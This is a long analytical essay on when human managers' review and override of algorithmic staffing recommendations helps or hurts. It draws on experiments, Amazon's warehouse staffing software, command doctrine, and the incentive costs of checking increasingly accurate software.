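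which is 0.2 on ordinary days and 0.8 on disrupted ones. A manager who always uses 0.5 does worse than the software on ordinary days and worse than their own judgement on disrupted ones. Yet this manager beats both over the whole period, so a firm that checks only the average would conclude that the collaboration works well. Choosing a better constant weight would help only a little. The best one, about 0.38, gives an overall error of 1.54, still worse than simply switching between the software and the manager.

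Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their account in three experiments with demand forecasts. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that people gave the algorithm too much weight when their private information was valuable and too little when it wasn't. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. If a manager can see that the staffing forecast uses past orders and the calendar but not the number of trailers in the yard, the manager knows that the trailers are a reason to change it. If the forecast already includes a holiday, adding people for the holiday would count it twice.

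The calculation above assumes that the manager's errors and the software's are unrelated, but they may not be. If both base tomorrow's estimate on last Monday's orders, and last Monday was unusual, both will be wrong in the same direction. When two estimates each have an error variance of 4, their average has an error variance of 2 if the errors are independent and 4 if they are identical. If the errors are identical, agreement between the manager and the software is no evidence that the plan is right.

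Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for this overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of when AI assistance helps. In the model, part of the effect of assistance is the value of the information the AI adds to what the person already knows. An accurate recommender can therefore be of little use to an experienced manager if both rely on the same facts.

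### What pooled experiments add

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, compared human–AI combinations with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two, although they usually did better than people alone. They tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person and to fall short when it was the AI. They also did worse in decision tasks than in tasks where people created something.

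The meta-analysis gives little reason to expect a manager's review of staffing recommendations to help by default, because the manager is making decisions, often with software that is better than they are on routine days. But in many of the laboratory tasks it averages, participants have no facts that the AI lacks, so they can improve on its answers only through better judgement. The average therefore can't settle whether review helps when a manager has information that the software lacks.

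*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists received AI predictions and whether they received contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. This supports giving a staffing manager time to find out what is happening in the yard, which may help more than a better display of the recommendation.

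Agarwal and Moehring (2025) also studied how to divide fact-checking between people and AI. Their best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit beyond dividing the cases. When participants gave the AI's confident predictions too little weight, it was mainly because they were overconfident in their own information rather than because they underestimated the AI.

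A firm that sends managers only the staffing plans its software is uncertain about can miss errors caused by hidden constraints. Software without certificate records will give the same confidence to sending an eleventh person to site B as to sending a tenth, so the certificate error would get through. The software's confidence can reflect uncertainty in the data it has, such as erratic demand, but not facts missing from that data.

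People working with an algorithm can make better decisions when they override it selectively. In Wang and colleagues' (2025) field experiment on loan applications, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also summarises, human evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone in all four conditions. They gained most when they looked for inconsistencies in the algorithm's assessment and used them as grounds to override it.

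McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, partly blame designers, who often build algorithms to predict outcomes without modelling how the recommendations will change people's decisions. If managers settle halfway between the forecast of tomorrow's headcount and their own estimate, the most accurate forecast may not be the most useful one to display.

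### Why laboratories find deference and workplaces find overrides

In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people followed most of the wrong advice they received, while Zara's managers rejected a large share of recommendations from software that had done well in its pilot. Much of this contrast comes from differences in what researchers can count. For example, a manager might receive 1,000 staffing recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong, and reject 90 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones.

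| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 810 | 60 |
| Overridden | 90 | 40 |

A laboratory researcher who knew the right answers would find that this manager followed 60 per cent of wrong advice, and would call the manager too deferential. But 90 of the 130 overrides in the firm's log (69 per cent) replaced a good plan, so a researcher working from the log would call the same manager too stubborn. Both figures are correct, because the first is a share of the wrong advice and the second is a share of the overrides.

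The analysis leaves out the 60 wrong recommendations that the manager accepted, because the log doesn't distinguish them from the 810 right ones. The log also doesn't record what the manager thought before seeing each recommendation. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had the same problem at Zara, where they could not tell whether a manager who kept the recommended price had been persuaded by it or had already planned to set it.

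A trial that randomly allows or forbids overrides correctly measures their net effect, but it does not reveal the errors that managers miss. The 60 missed errors would occur in both groups and cancel out in the comparison, so even a perfect trial could show that overrides improve plans without showing that managers miss most of the mistakes.

Workers also have reasons to resist recommendations, such as their own experience of the job, that laboratory experiments usually leave out. In a field study by Liu and colleagues (2023), ride-sharing drivers were less likely to follow recommendations about where to drive when these conflicted with their own experience of a place at that time of day, or with what other drivers were doing. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi's field experiment with a vending-machine business, found that workers were reluctant to follow the algorithm's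 advice on which drinks to stock, but more willing once the algorithm included their own forecasts.

Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, an account of research at the University of Arkansas, reports that managers react more strongly to poor performance from AI-based forecasting systems than from traditional ones. John Aloysius, commenting on the findings, suggests that people expect more of AI because of the data and complex algorithms behind it. Users also made smaller adjustments as the algorithms improved. Their resistance is therefore partly a response to evidence of how well the system performs, and a firm that replaces a poor forecasting system with a good one can expect it to fade.

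In an online experiment with 754 managers (Dargnies et al., 2024), the share who delegated hiring decisions to an algorithm rose from 34 to 50 per cent when they learned how well they themselves had done. Shift managers rarely get such feedback on their own headcounts.

### When is a review worth making?

The manager with 130 overrides made things worse more than twice as often as better. Whether the firm should keep that manager's review depends on what each kind of change costs. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, d the share of wrong ones that the manager catches, and L the loss avoided by each catch. Let f be the share of right recommendations that the manager rejects and C the cost of each such rejection. Review pays if

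(1 − p) × d × L > p × f × C.

Suppose that catching an error saves 10 worker-hours (L = 10) and rejecting a good plan wastes 2 (C = 2). For the manager in the table, p = 0.9, d = 0.4 and f = 0.1. The 40 catches save 400 worker-hours and the 90 mistaken overrides waste 180, so the firm gains 220 hours over 1,000 recommendations, or 0.22 per decision. Although most of the overrides are mistaken, the firm would lose this gain if it ended the reviews.

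The gain disappears as the software improves, even if the manager stays exactly as good:

| Share of recommendations that are right (p) | Saved by catches | Lost to mistaken overrides | Net gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.18 | +0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | +0.01 |
| 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.196 | −0.116 |

The break-even point is

p = dL ÷ (dL + fC) = 4 ÷ 4.2 = 0.952.

The better reviewers are at telling good recommendations from bad ones, the more accurate the software can be before review stops being worthwhile. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), 15 labour-ward nurses played a simulation in which software recommended how to manage patients. They rejected 112 of 127 low-quality recommendations (d = 0.88) and 15 of 129 high-quality ones (f = 0.12). With the same L and C, review by people with those rates would be worthwhile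 until the software was right about 97.4 per cent of the time.

Those rates would probably not hold in a workplace with good software. Almost half of the recommendations the nurses saw were poor, so they had good reason to examine each one. Someone who sees a bad plan once in 50 shifts may stop checking, and d will fall as p rises. A firm that measures d while its software is new and assumes it stays the same will overestimate the value of later reviews.

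The formula also treats the manager's time as free. At p = 0.95 the gain is 0.01 worker-hours, or 36 seconds, so a review that takes a minute already costs more than it saves. At p = 0.90 the manager has about 13 minutes. If r is the time a review takes, the firm should subtract it:

net gain = (1 − p) × d × L − p × f × C − r.

Review can be more useful on some days than the overall value of p suggests. Suppose one day in ten is disrupted, and the software is right on 60 per cent of those days and 98.9 per cent of the others. It is then right 95 per cent of the time overall, and reviewing every plan gains almost nothing. With d and f unchanged, reviewing only the disrupted days gains 1.48 worker-hours per review, or about 0.15 per day averaged over all days. Someone still has to recognise a disrupted day before the plan takes effect, and may learn of it from a phone call about a broken conveyor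 rather than from the software.

L is an average too, and some losses should not be averaged with others. If a bad recommendation would put an uncertified person on a dangerous machine, the firm should not weigh that against a few idle hours. It has to block the assignment or have somebody check it, regardless of the formula's result. The rule also counts every override of a wrong plan as a full correction, even one that only reduces the error.

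The rule also leaves out what a firm can learn from an override, as Alibaba did from its packers, and what managers learn by making plans themselves. A review that loses a few minutes may reveal a limit that the firm can permanently add to the software. These benefits are real but hard to measure in worker-hours, so a firm could use them to justify almost any amount of checking unless it records what it learned from the overrides.

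L and C also depend on whose losses are counted. If site B has to give up a worker so that site A can have an extra one, A's manager doesn't bear B's loss. An override can therefore pass the test with the manager's values of L and C but fail it with the firm's. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers at Amazon distrusted staffing recommendations that seemed to threaten their area's productivity, and that many found ways to add hours.

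## What happened when Amazon managers rejected staffing software?

Amazon and its warehouse managers have disagreed over staffing software since at least 2019. The company later built systems that recommend moves far more often, and in 2026 it tested software that enforces them.

### AutoFlow at one warehouse

Amazon's managers once used Excel and instinct to decide how many people each station needed, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, which visited a warehouse near Seattle in 2021. In about 2014, the company brought spreadsheet experts from its warehouses to Seattle, where software engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. An early version recommended putting half a person at one station and half at another. Requiring the program to assign whole numbers of people prevents this mistake.

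In spring 2019, executives told managers at the BFI4 warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, which refreshed its staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but the executives mostly wanted them to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He thought his team would do better than the software and found the order hard to accept.

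AutoFlow at first overreacted to modest shifts in demand. Workers hurried to new stations, then returned to their old ones a couple of hours later. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the software improved over time but gives no figures. By then, Shobe was general manager of the whole warehouse. No one published a comparison with a similar warehouse where managers kept overriding the software. The engineers may have learned from failures that managers would otherwise have prevented, or they might have found the same faults by listening to the managers.

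### A new calculation every three minutes

In June 2026, Business Insider reported on internal documents about a newer system, Full Facility Load Balancing. According to *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, Dagens PS's Swedish summary of the article, the system analyses package volumes, forecasts and other operating data about every three minutes and recommends moving people between parts of the warehouse. Amazon saw particular potential in using it for loading packages into carts and containers. Its internal reviews had found that many warehouses missed their productivity targets while people stood at stations that had temporarily run out of work.

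A system that recalculates every three minutes does so 160 times in an eight-hour shift, compared with 32 times for AutoFlow. A manager who spent one minute checking each of the 160 results would need two hours and 40 minutes.

In the documents, Amazon projected that large-scale use would save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. The company disputes both figures, calling them inaccurate and the product of hypothetical models rather than real productivity, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). They may also be a single estimate in two forms:

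$193 million ÷ 7 million hours = about $27.60 an hour.

That looks like the cost of an hour's labour. If so, the dollar figure adds no evidence beyond the hours. It is also accurate only if every hour saved in the model reduces the wage bill, but someone who spends ten fewer minutes idle still gets paid for the whole shift. Amazon saves money only if it handles more packages with the same staff or schedules fewer people.

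### What the managers objected to

Business Insider reported on managers' resistance in July, using internal documents and Slack messages. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, describes two more tools: DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station, which automatically records when support staff sign in.

Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked the engineers to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to switch enforcement off temporarily. Other managers repeatedly made similar requests, or wanted warehouse leaders to be able to switch it off themselves.

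Managers complained that the software recommended cutting staff after brief dips in volume, pulled people away from urgent work, and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers. Workers sometimes could not take on new tasks while the systems synchronised. One manager reported that automatic staffing changes left packages circling the warehouse instead of going through the first time.

The complaint about brief dips is believable, because AutoFlow had the same fault in 2019 and three-minute counts vary a good deal by chance. The circling packages suggest a badly chosen objective or a missing constraint. Moving an idle worker reduces idle time at one station, but the move is a net loss if packages then miss that station and have to come round again.

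Another manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who was 6 foot 3 and 250 pounds, was much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67, under 5 feet tall and under 100 pounds. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) gives the message in English, and El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* interprets "chasing" as chasing packages. Age and build are weaker evidence than a record of someone's work, though the manager may have watched both people do the job and known who was faster. A firm that assigned jobs by age could also be discriminating.

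Some managers wanted extra people to protect their own area's productivity, but others believed the work required more people than the software recommended. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses were overstaffed and that people there altered time records to hide hours.

### "Hard enforcement" and Amazon's reply

Amazon's planners concluded from the overrides that recommendations alone would not change managers' behaviour. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," they wrote in one planning document. They intended to limit how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations and to track every deviation, according to newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek summary. One of their measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual interventions. Amazon could achieve that by blocking overrides, even if its warehouses ran no better.

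Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July article was wrong. The company said it was testing the technology at a small number of US warehouses, where the software gave managers better information and managers still made the final staffing decisions. It also said that some of the quoted views came from an early planning document, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. According to Amazon, the Slack channel had only a few managers and was for gathering feedback on the pilot.

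Most of this reply is compatible with the documents. The pilot could have been small even if the company planned to extend it to dozens of warehouses, and managers could have had the final say in July even if the company planned to restrict them by December. The claim that managers had the final say is harder to reconcile with the enforcement test, when one of them had to ask a product manager to turn it off.

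Outsiders cannot tell from the messages how common the complaints were. People use a feedback channel to report problems, so it would contain plenty of complaints even if most shifts went well. The published accounts also omit how many recommendations managers received, how many they rejected and how those shifts turned out. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether rejecting the recommendations made staffing better or worse. The planning documents are evidence of what some Amazon employees wanted to do, and the company may have changed its plans since.

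Amazon is also automating labour planning outside this pilot. In *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, an engineer's profile on an Amazon website, Kamnani describes a platform that supports labour planning at more than 100 North American sort centres. The profile presents it as a step towards "fully autonomous, 'hands-off-the-wheel' planning". TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* reports that Amazon gave almost the same name, Hands off the Wheel, to a programme for automating office work. That programme affected the work of the managers who stocked Amazon's warehouses, among others.

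In August, BGR described the stricter controls as a plan, and in late October it was still unclear whether Amazon had introduced them. By then the company was preparing for its busiest season, for which it planned to hire more than 300,000 people, 20 per cent more than the year before (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*). If Amazon enforced staffing plans over the holidays, the software would have to predict the pace of many people with little or no work record.

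### What managers add, and how they do harm

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, describe Amazon's managers from the perspective of warehouse workers. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. She interviewed no managers and had no access to the warehouses, so the study's account of managers is limited to what workers knew or believed. The software it covers tracks work rather than recommending staffing, but a staffing recommender needs data on how fast people work, and the study shows how such data can become unreliable.

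When a conveyor stops, the scanners record that a worker has stopped scanning. A manager who knows about the breakdown can accept the worker's explanation and clear the record. Cheon and Erickson call a manager in this role a "context prober", someone who finds out whether an odd figure has an innocent cause. Scanners also miss some jobs, such as restocking stations and clearing empty totes, so people have to enter that work by hand. A recommender that counted only scanned work would have no basis for assigning anyone to those jobs.

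Managers can also use this discretion unfairly. One worker was logged as taking an hour's break while working, but avoided trouble because management knew and trusted them. The worker thought others might not be so lucky. Another said that managers sometimes gave workers warnings for gaps that were not their fault. A third, who helped run the picking process, tried to give people varied days but on busy ones sent someone picking for ten hours. Managers may also know their workers less well than they used to. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that a logistics warehouse manager in the United States supervised about 10 workers in 2012 and almost twice as many by 2020.

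One of the interviewed workers independently described managers hiding hours. The reason was throughput per hour, which is total volume divided by total hours and reflects badly on a manager when it is low. Suppose a team handles 6,000 packages in 100 worker-hours, or 60 an hour. If the manager reassigns 20 of those hours to another activity in the records, the team appears to handle 75 an hour. Software that learned from these records would recommend

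6,000 ÷ 75 = 80 worker-hours

for the same work the next day, 20 too few. The manager would then have a good reason to override the recommendation, and the same reason as before to hide the extra hours. An engineer who saw only the records would think the manager was rejecting a sound plan. Enforcing the plan would leave the team 20 hours short.

Workers also distort the records. One described scanning the same book and shelf ten times in a row and then shelving all ten copies at once, which makes the system register very fast work.

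### Can Amazon measure accuracy without enforcement?

Amazon's planners also wrote that without enforcement, nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy. This argument for enforcement applies whether or not managers are wrong.

Nobody sees how a rejected plan would have turned out. Comparing shifts where managers followed the software with shifts where they overrode it doesn't solve this, because managers choose when to override. In an invented example, managers follow the software on 80 ordinary shifts and override it on 20 disrupted ones.

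| | Late orders per shift under the software's plan | Late orders per shift under the manager's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary shifts | 2 (observed) | 2 (never observed) |
| 20 disrupted shifts | 30 (never observed) | 10 (observed) |

Each override prevented 20 late orders, but an analyst could easily conclude from the firm's log that overrides cause delays. The log contains 2 late orders per shift when managers follow the software and 10 when they override it.

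If Amazon required managers to always follow the software, it still could not tell whether the managers' plans would have done better. It would see the 30 late orders under the software's plans, but not the 10 there would have been under the managers' plans.

Amazon can also check the software's forecasts without making managers follow its staffing recommendations. If the software forecasts 1,200 orders and 1,320 arrive, the forecast was 120 too low regardless of how many people the manager rostered. This works for customers' orders because staffing barely affects how many arrive on a given day. It works less well for a single station, where volume depends partly on how many people are working at the stations before it.

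Engineers can check the managers' complaint about brief dips in a similar way, by running the software without following its recommendations. If it recommends cutting a crew from six to five at 10:00, and the packages that arrive over the next 15 minutes need six, the recommendation was wrong. Counting such cases over a month would show whether the complaint was justified.

Amazon could test whether enforcing the software's staffing recommendations improves results by enforcing them on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers override them freely on the others. It would then compare late orders, hours worked and injuries. Managers would be able to stop enforcement in an emergency. The retail experiment that blocked weak price proposals at random used the same principle.

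The number of shifts required depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

2 × (2.8 × s ÷ d)² shifts,

where s is the standard deviation from one shift to the next. Suppose output per worker-hour has a standard deviation of 5 per cent. A handful of shifts in each group would then be enough to reveal a 10 per cent drop. Detecting a gain of 2.4 per cent, the figure Amazon's researchers got in simulators, would take about 68 shifts in each group. Four warehouses with two shifts a day could complete those 136 shifts in 17 days. If one shift's backlog affected the next, Amazon would have to randomise longer periods, and the trial would take longer.

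The analysis has to keep enforced shifts in the enforcement group even if a manager pressed the stop button. Suppose managers stop 4 of 20 enforced shifts, and those 4 average 200 late orders while the other 16 average 50. All 20 together average 80. If shifts with free overrides average 70, enforcement did worse, but an analyst who left out the stopped shifts would compare 50 with 70 and conclude that it did better.

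Managers' reasons for stopping enforcement would also help the engineers find faults. The manager who wanted enforcement turned off at once had promised to explain why, and Amazon could have compared that explanation with the package counts from those minutes.

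## Does naming a responsible person ensure that the plan is judged?

Amazon responded to the reports about its staffing software by saying that managers still made the final decisions. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, points out that firms and governments often give this assurance when AI is used in risky work. A manager's name on every roster doesn't guarantee that the manager made the decision, because a manager can sign a roster without considering it, or consider it carefully but have no power to change it.

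### In the loop, on the loop, in command

European policy documents distinguish three kinds of human oversight, defined in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every decision the system makes, which the Commission says is often neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it as it runs. With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. They can also set how much discretion its users have and make sure that someone can override it.

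The three roles would differ under Amazon's newer system, which recalculates staffing every three minutes. A manager in the loop would have to approve 160 results in an eight-hour shift. A manager on the loop would watch the results and step in when something looked wrong. A manager in command would decide whether to use the system during the holiday rush and who may depart from its recommendations.

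"Human in command" entered European policy through *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion on AI's effects on work and society by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body. In the press release, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, explained that besides keeping technical control, people should decide "if, when and how" to use AI and which tasks to hand over to it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) later listed all three approaches as ways to achieve proper oversight.

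None of these definitions requires a single named person, so a committee could be "in command" of staffing software without any member having to answer for tomorrow's roster. Under the stricter meaning, which is closer to military command, one named person makes the final decision and answers for it.

### One commander and a staff

No commander can personally gather everything a plan depends on, so a staff does much of the work. In a US Army handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, staff members seek information in their own fields, assess how it affects each course of action, and make recommendations. One commander then chooses. Under the Australian Defence Force's doctrine publication *Command* (2024), the authority to command goes to an individual, never to a group. That individual answers for what the unit does or fails to do, even without personal knowledge or fault. Under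 this model, a staffing recommender prepares options as a staff would, and a person chooses among them.

The Australian doctrine combines this strict accountability with real power, since a person can be responsible only if they have the authority and ability to do what others expect of them. Commanders may delegate tasks but remain accountable for the result. They must also rank conflicting aims. In training, people generally come before equipment, and equipment before the mission, while on operations the mission generally comes first. Someone who runs two warehouses must similarly rank late orders, tired workers and the wage bill, but software with a single objective has already set that ranking for them.

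Armies don't always follow the model. In *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, Vego (2018), a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that only the commander should make the decision. He complains that in practice the staff prepares briefings for almost every step, and the commander's role has shrunk. A commander who took a full part in the process would not need the briefings. Vego argues from doctrine and doesn't measure anything, but a planner could easily face the same danger of being solely responsible for a decision that other people, or a program, have largely shaped.

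In 2026 the defence outlet War on the Rocks described a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software and human planners both produced courses of action. The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of its options were viable. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of theirs were viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and the trial lasted only two weeks. Experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the software's options unworkable. The article recommends leaving decisions about risk to the commander, but warns that reviewing a polished plan is a different mental task from building one.

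### The case for a human final decision, premise by premise

The argument for letting a person decide on a staffing plan depends on five premises:

1. The software omits something that matters to the plan.
2. A person knows about it.
3. That person notices that it conflicts with the recommendation.
4. That person has the authority and the time to act.
5. The corrections do more good than mistaken overrides do harm.

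McKay's observations of factory schedulers showed that software omits things that matter. On many days, though, it omits nothing important, and each constraint the firm adds to the software makes such omissions less common.

Usually somebody knows the missing fact, but that person may not be the one who signs the plan. The yard supervisor has counted the trailers, and the packers know which conveyor keeps jamming, but a planner at head office may not have heard about either.

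A planner can also know a fact and not see that it conflicts with the plan. Several pilots in the flight-planning experiment had drawn a better route themselves and still went back to the computer's. Similarly, a planner who knows that only ten people hold the certificate for site B's machines can read "9 at A, 11 at B" without noticing that the plan assigns more people to B than are certified.

Whether a manager has the authority and time to judge a plan depends almost entirely on the firm. A manager who has to ask a product manager to switch off enforcement lacks the authority, and one who receives a new plan every three minutes lacks the time. A firm can fix either problem if it wants to, but it can't ensure that a manager pays attention.

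The two trials with car-parts buyers gave opposite results on whether corrections do more good than mistaken overrides do harm. Under the break-even rule, the answer depends partly on how accurate the software is.

The first four premises must all hold on the same day, so modest weaknesses add up. Suppose the software has produced 100 bad plans because of missing facts. The manager knows the missing fact in 80 per cent of these cases, notices the conflict in half of those, and can act in 80 per cent of the cases where they notice it. The share of bad plans that the manager corrects is

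0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

About two thirds of the bad plans go ahead, although the manager knew of the problem in 80 of the 100 cases. The share of bad plans stopped would rise to 40 per cent if the firm gave the manager full authority and enough time, or to 58 per cent if the manager instead noticed 90 per cent of the conflicts. Under strict enforcement, no bad plans would be stopped, however much the manager knew.

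The two weakest premises are that the person notices the conflict and, once the software is good, that the person's corrections outweigh the mistaken overrides. The premise that the person has authority is also weak wherever the firm has withheld it. Naming a responsible person does little about most of these problems. It doesn't add certificate records to the software or bring news from the yard, and the manager still has authority only if the firm grants it. It might, however, make the manager examine the plan more closely.

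### Do people check more when they are responsible?

In a flight-simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), summarised in *Check the box!*, people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated advice more and showed less automation bias. The effect therefore depended on what people were accountable for. A manager who has to answer only for publishing the roster by six in the evening has no similar reason to check whether five people are enough.

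A second signature may not help either. In another flight simulation, crews were as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) tested responsibility in a task closer to staffing. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as personnel managers and filled two posts. For each post, they chose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated their suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants who lacked an essential requirement scored too high, and one scored too low because the dashboard had missed an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

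One group read only a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information before deciding. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. The table shows the results. The figures for detailed pages come from the first post.

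| | Basic description | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked because I felt responsible" (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages visited | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen, first post (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second post (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

People given the responsibility instruction agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but the computer logged no significant increase in checking compared with the group given the basic description. They also made no better choices. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking but didn't significantly improve choices.

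These results don't prove that responsibility has no effect. Each group had only about 30 people, and the data are compatible with anything from four fewer detailed pages to eight more. The task was also easy enough that every group averaged more than four right choices out of five, which left little room to improve. Kupfer and colleagues suggest two further explanations. People in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, which may have made everyone feel responsible. Earlier research also found that people perform better when they must answer for how they reach a decision, but not when they must answer for its outcome.

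That distinction matters in a warehouse, where a roster can be sensible and still fail because a truck broke down. A firm that judges managers on how the shift ended will punish some good decisions and reward some careless ones. It could instead ask managers which facts they checked and why they chose that number of workers. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who checked more of the detailed pages tended to choose more of the right applicants. But a firm that only has managers confirm that they checked each plan may get more confirmations without more checking.

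### Why careful checking becomes harder to pay for

A firm could pay managers for good decisions instead of appealing to their sense of duty. Bastani and Cachon (2025) describe a difficulty with this, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox. As AI becomes more reliable, a person must spend more effort reviewing output that is almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a partly AI-generated summary of their research, lists three ways a rational firm might respond even when a person and an AI together would do best: delay using the AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

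Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Their running example is people who label data with an AI's help, but the same reasoning applies to a manager who reviews rosters. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and e the share of those errors that the manager catches. The share of final plans that are right is then

1 − w × (1 − e).

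Suppose that the effort of checking costs the manager the equivalent of 10e² dollars per plan, so that catching half of the errors costs $2.50. The firm cannot see the effort, so it pays a bonus of R dollars for each plan that turns out right. An extra unit of e earns the manager R × w and costs 20e. The manager checks up to the point where the two are equal:

R × w = 20e.

To get the manager to catch half of the errors, the firm has to set R at 10 ÷ w.

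| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Bonus for each right plan | Average pay per plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $95 |
| 5% | $200 | $195 |
| 2% | $500 | $495 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $995 |

If the software is wrong once in a hundred times, the firm pays $995 for checks that cost the manager $2.50. A manager who never opens the plan would still collect the bonus 99 times out of 100, so almost all the money rewards the software's accuracy. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. This holds even with random spot checks or bonuses for a high average score, although the cost may grow more slowly than in the table.

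The proof assumes that a payment cannot be negative. If the firm could fine the manager $1,000 for every wrong plan, the manager would have the same reason to check. With software that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the fines would average only $5 per plan. No manager would welcome such a contract, but the threat of dismissal after a bad shift works in much the same way. Severe blame makes the manager bear the risk of errors that nobody could reasonably have caught, even though it may look like an inexpensive way to get plans checked.

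The model also leaves out professional pride and concern for colleagues, which lead many people to check things even without a bonus. The Wharton summary asserts that professional norms are not enough when AI rarely fails. An experiment with recruiters supports part of that claim. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes a working paper by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with a worse AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, stayed more alert and improved with practice.

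Getting plans checked costs a firm much less if people can tell when the software is likely to fail. In an earlier example, one day in ten was disrupted, and the software was right 60 per cent of the time on those days and 95 per cent overall. A firm that pays for right plans every day needs a bonus of $200, which averages $195 a day. If it pays only on disrupted days, when the software is wrong 40 per cent of the time, a bonus of $25 is enough, which averages $2 a day over all days. The manager then misses the few errors on ordinary days. Errors on disrupted days make up four fifths of the total, and the manager still catches half of them. The firm and the manager have to agree beforehand on what counts as a disrupted day.

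Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors and pay managers for correcting them. Suppose the firm replaces one recommendation in 20 with one it knows to be wrong, and pays $200 each time the manager corrects it. The manager has the same incentive to check as before, since 0.05 × $200 = $10, and catches half of the planted errors. The payments cost the firm an average of $5 per plan, whether the software itself is wrong 10 per cent of the time or 1 per cent.

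If a warehouse manager misses a planted error, somebody else has to stop it from reaching the shop floor. The firm also can't plant an error about a fact it doesn't know, and a manager who gets used to spotting headcounts that are obviously too low may never learn to phone the yard. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people caught in the past, which would help. A past case of an uncertified worker on B's roster is a more realistic test than an invented arithmetic slip, though managers may still learn to recognise old cases.

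### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in an impossible position of responsibility a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, a person in a complex automated system may become, by accident or on purpose, the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions", she wrote in a 2019 paper quoted in the Straits Times column.

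Suppose the software sends an eleventh person to site B, that person has no certificate, and someone gets hurt. The shift manager's name is on the roster. The manager had two minutes to approve it, the screen did not show certificates, and the engineers had turned down a request to add them. Disciplining the manager would answer the question of who was responsible, but tomorrow's roster could contain the same mistake.

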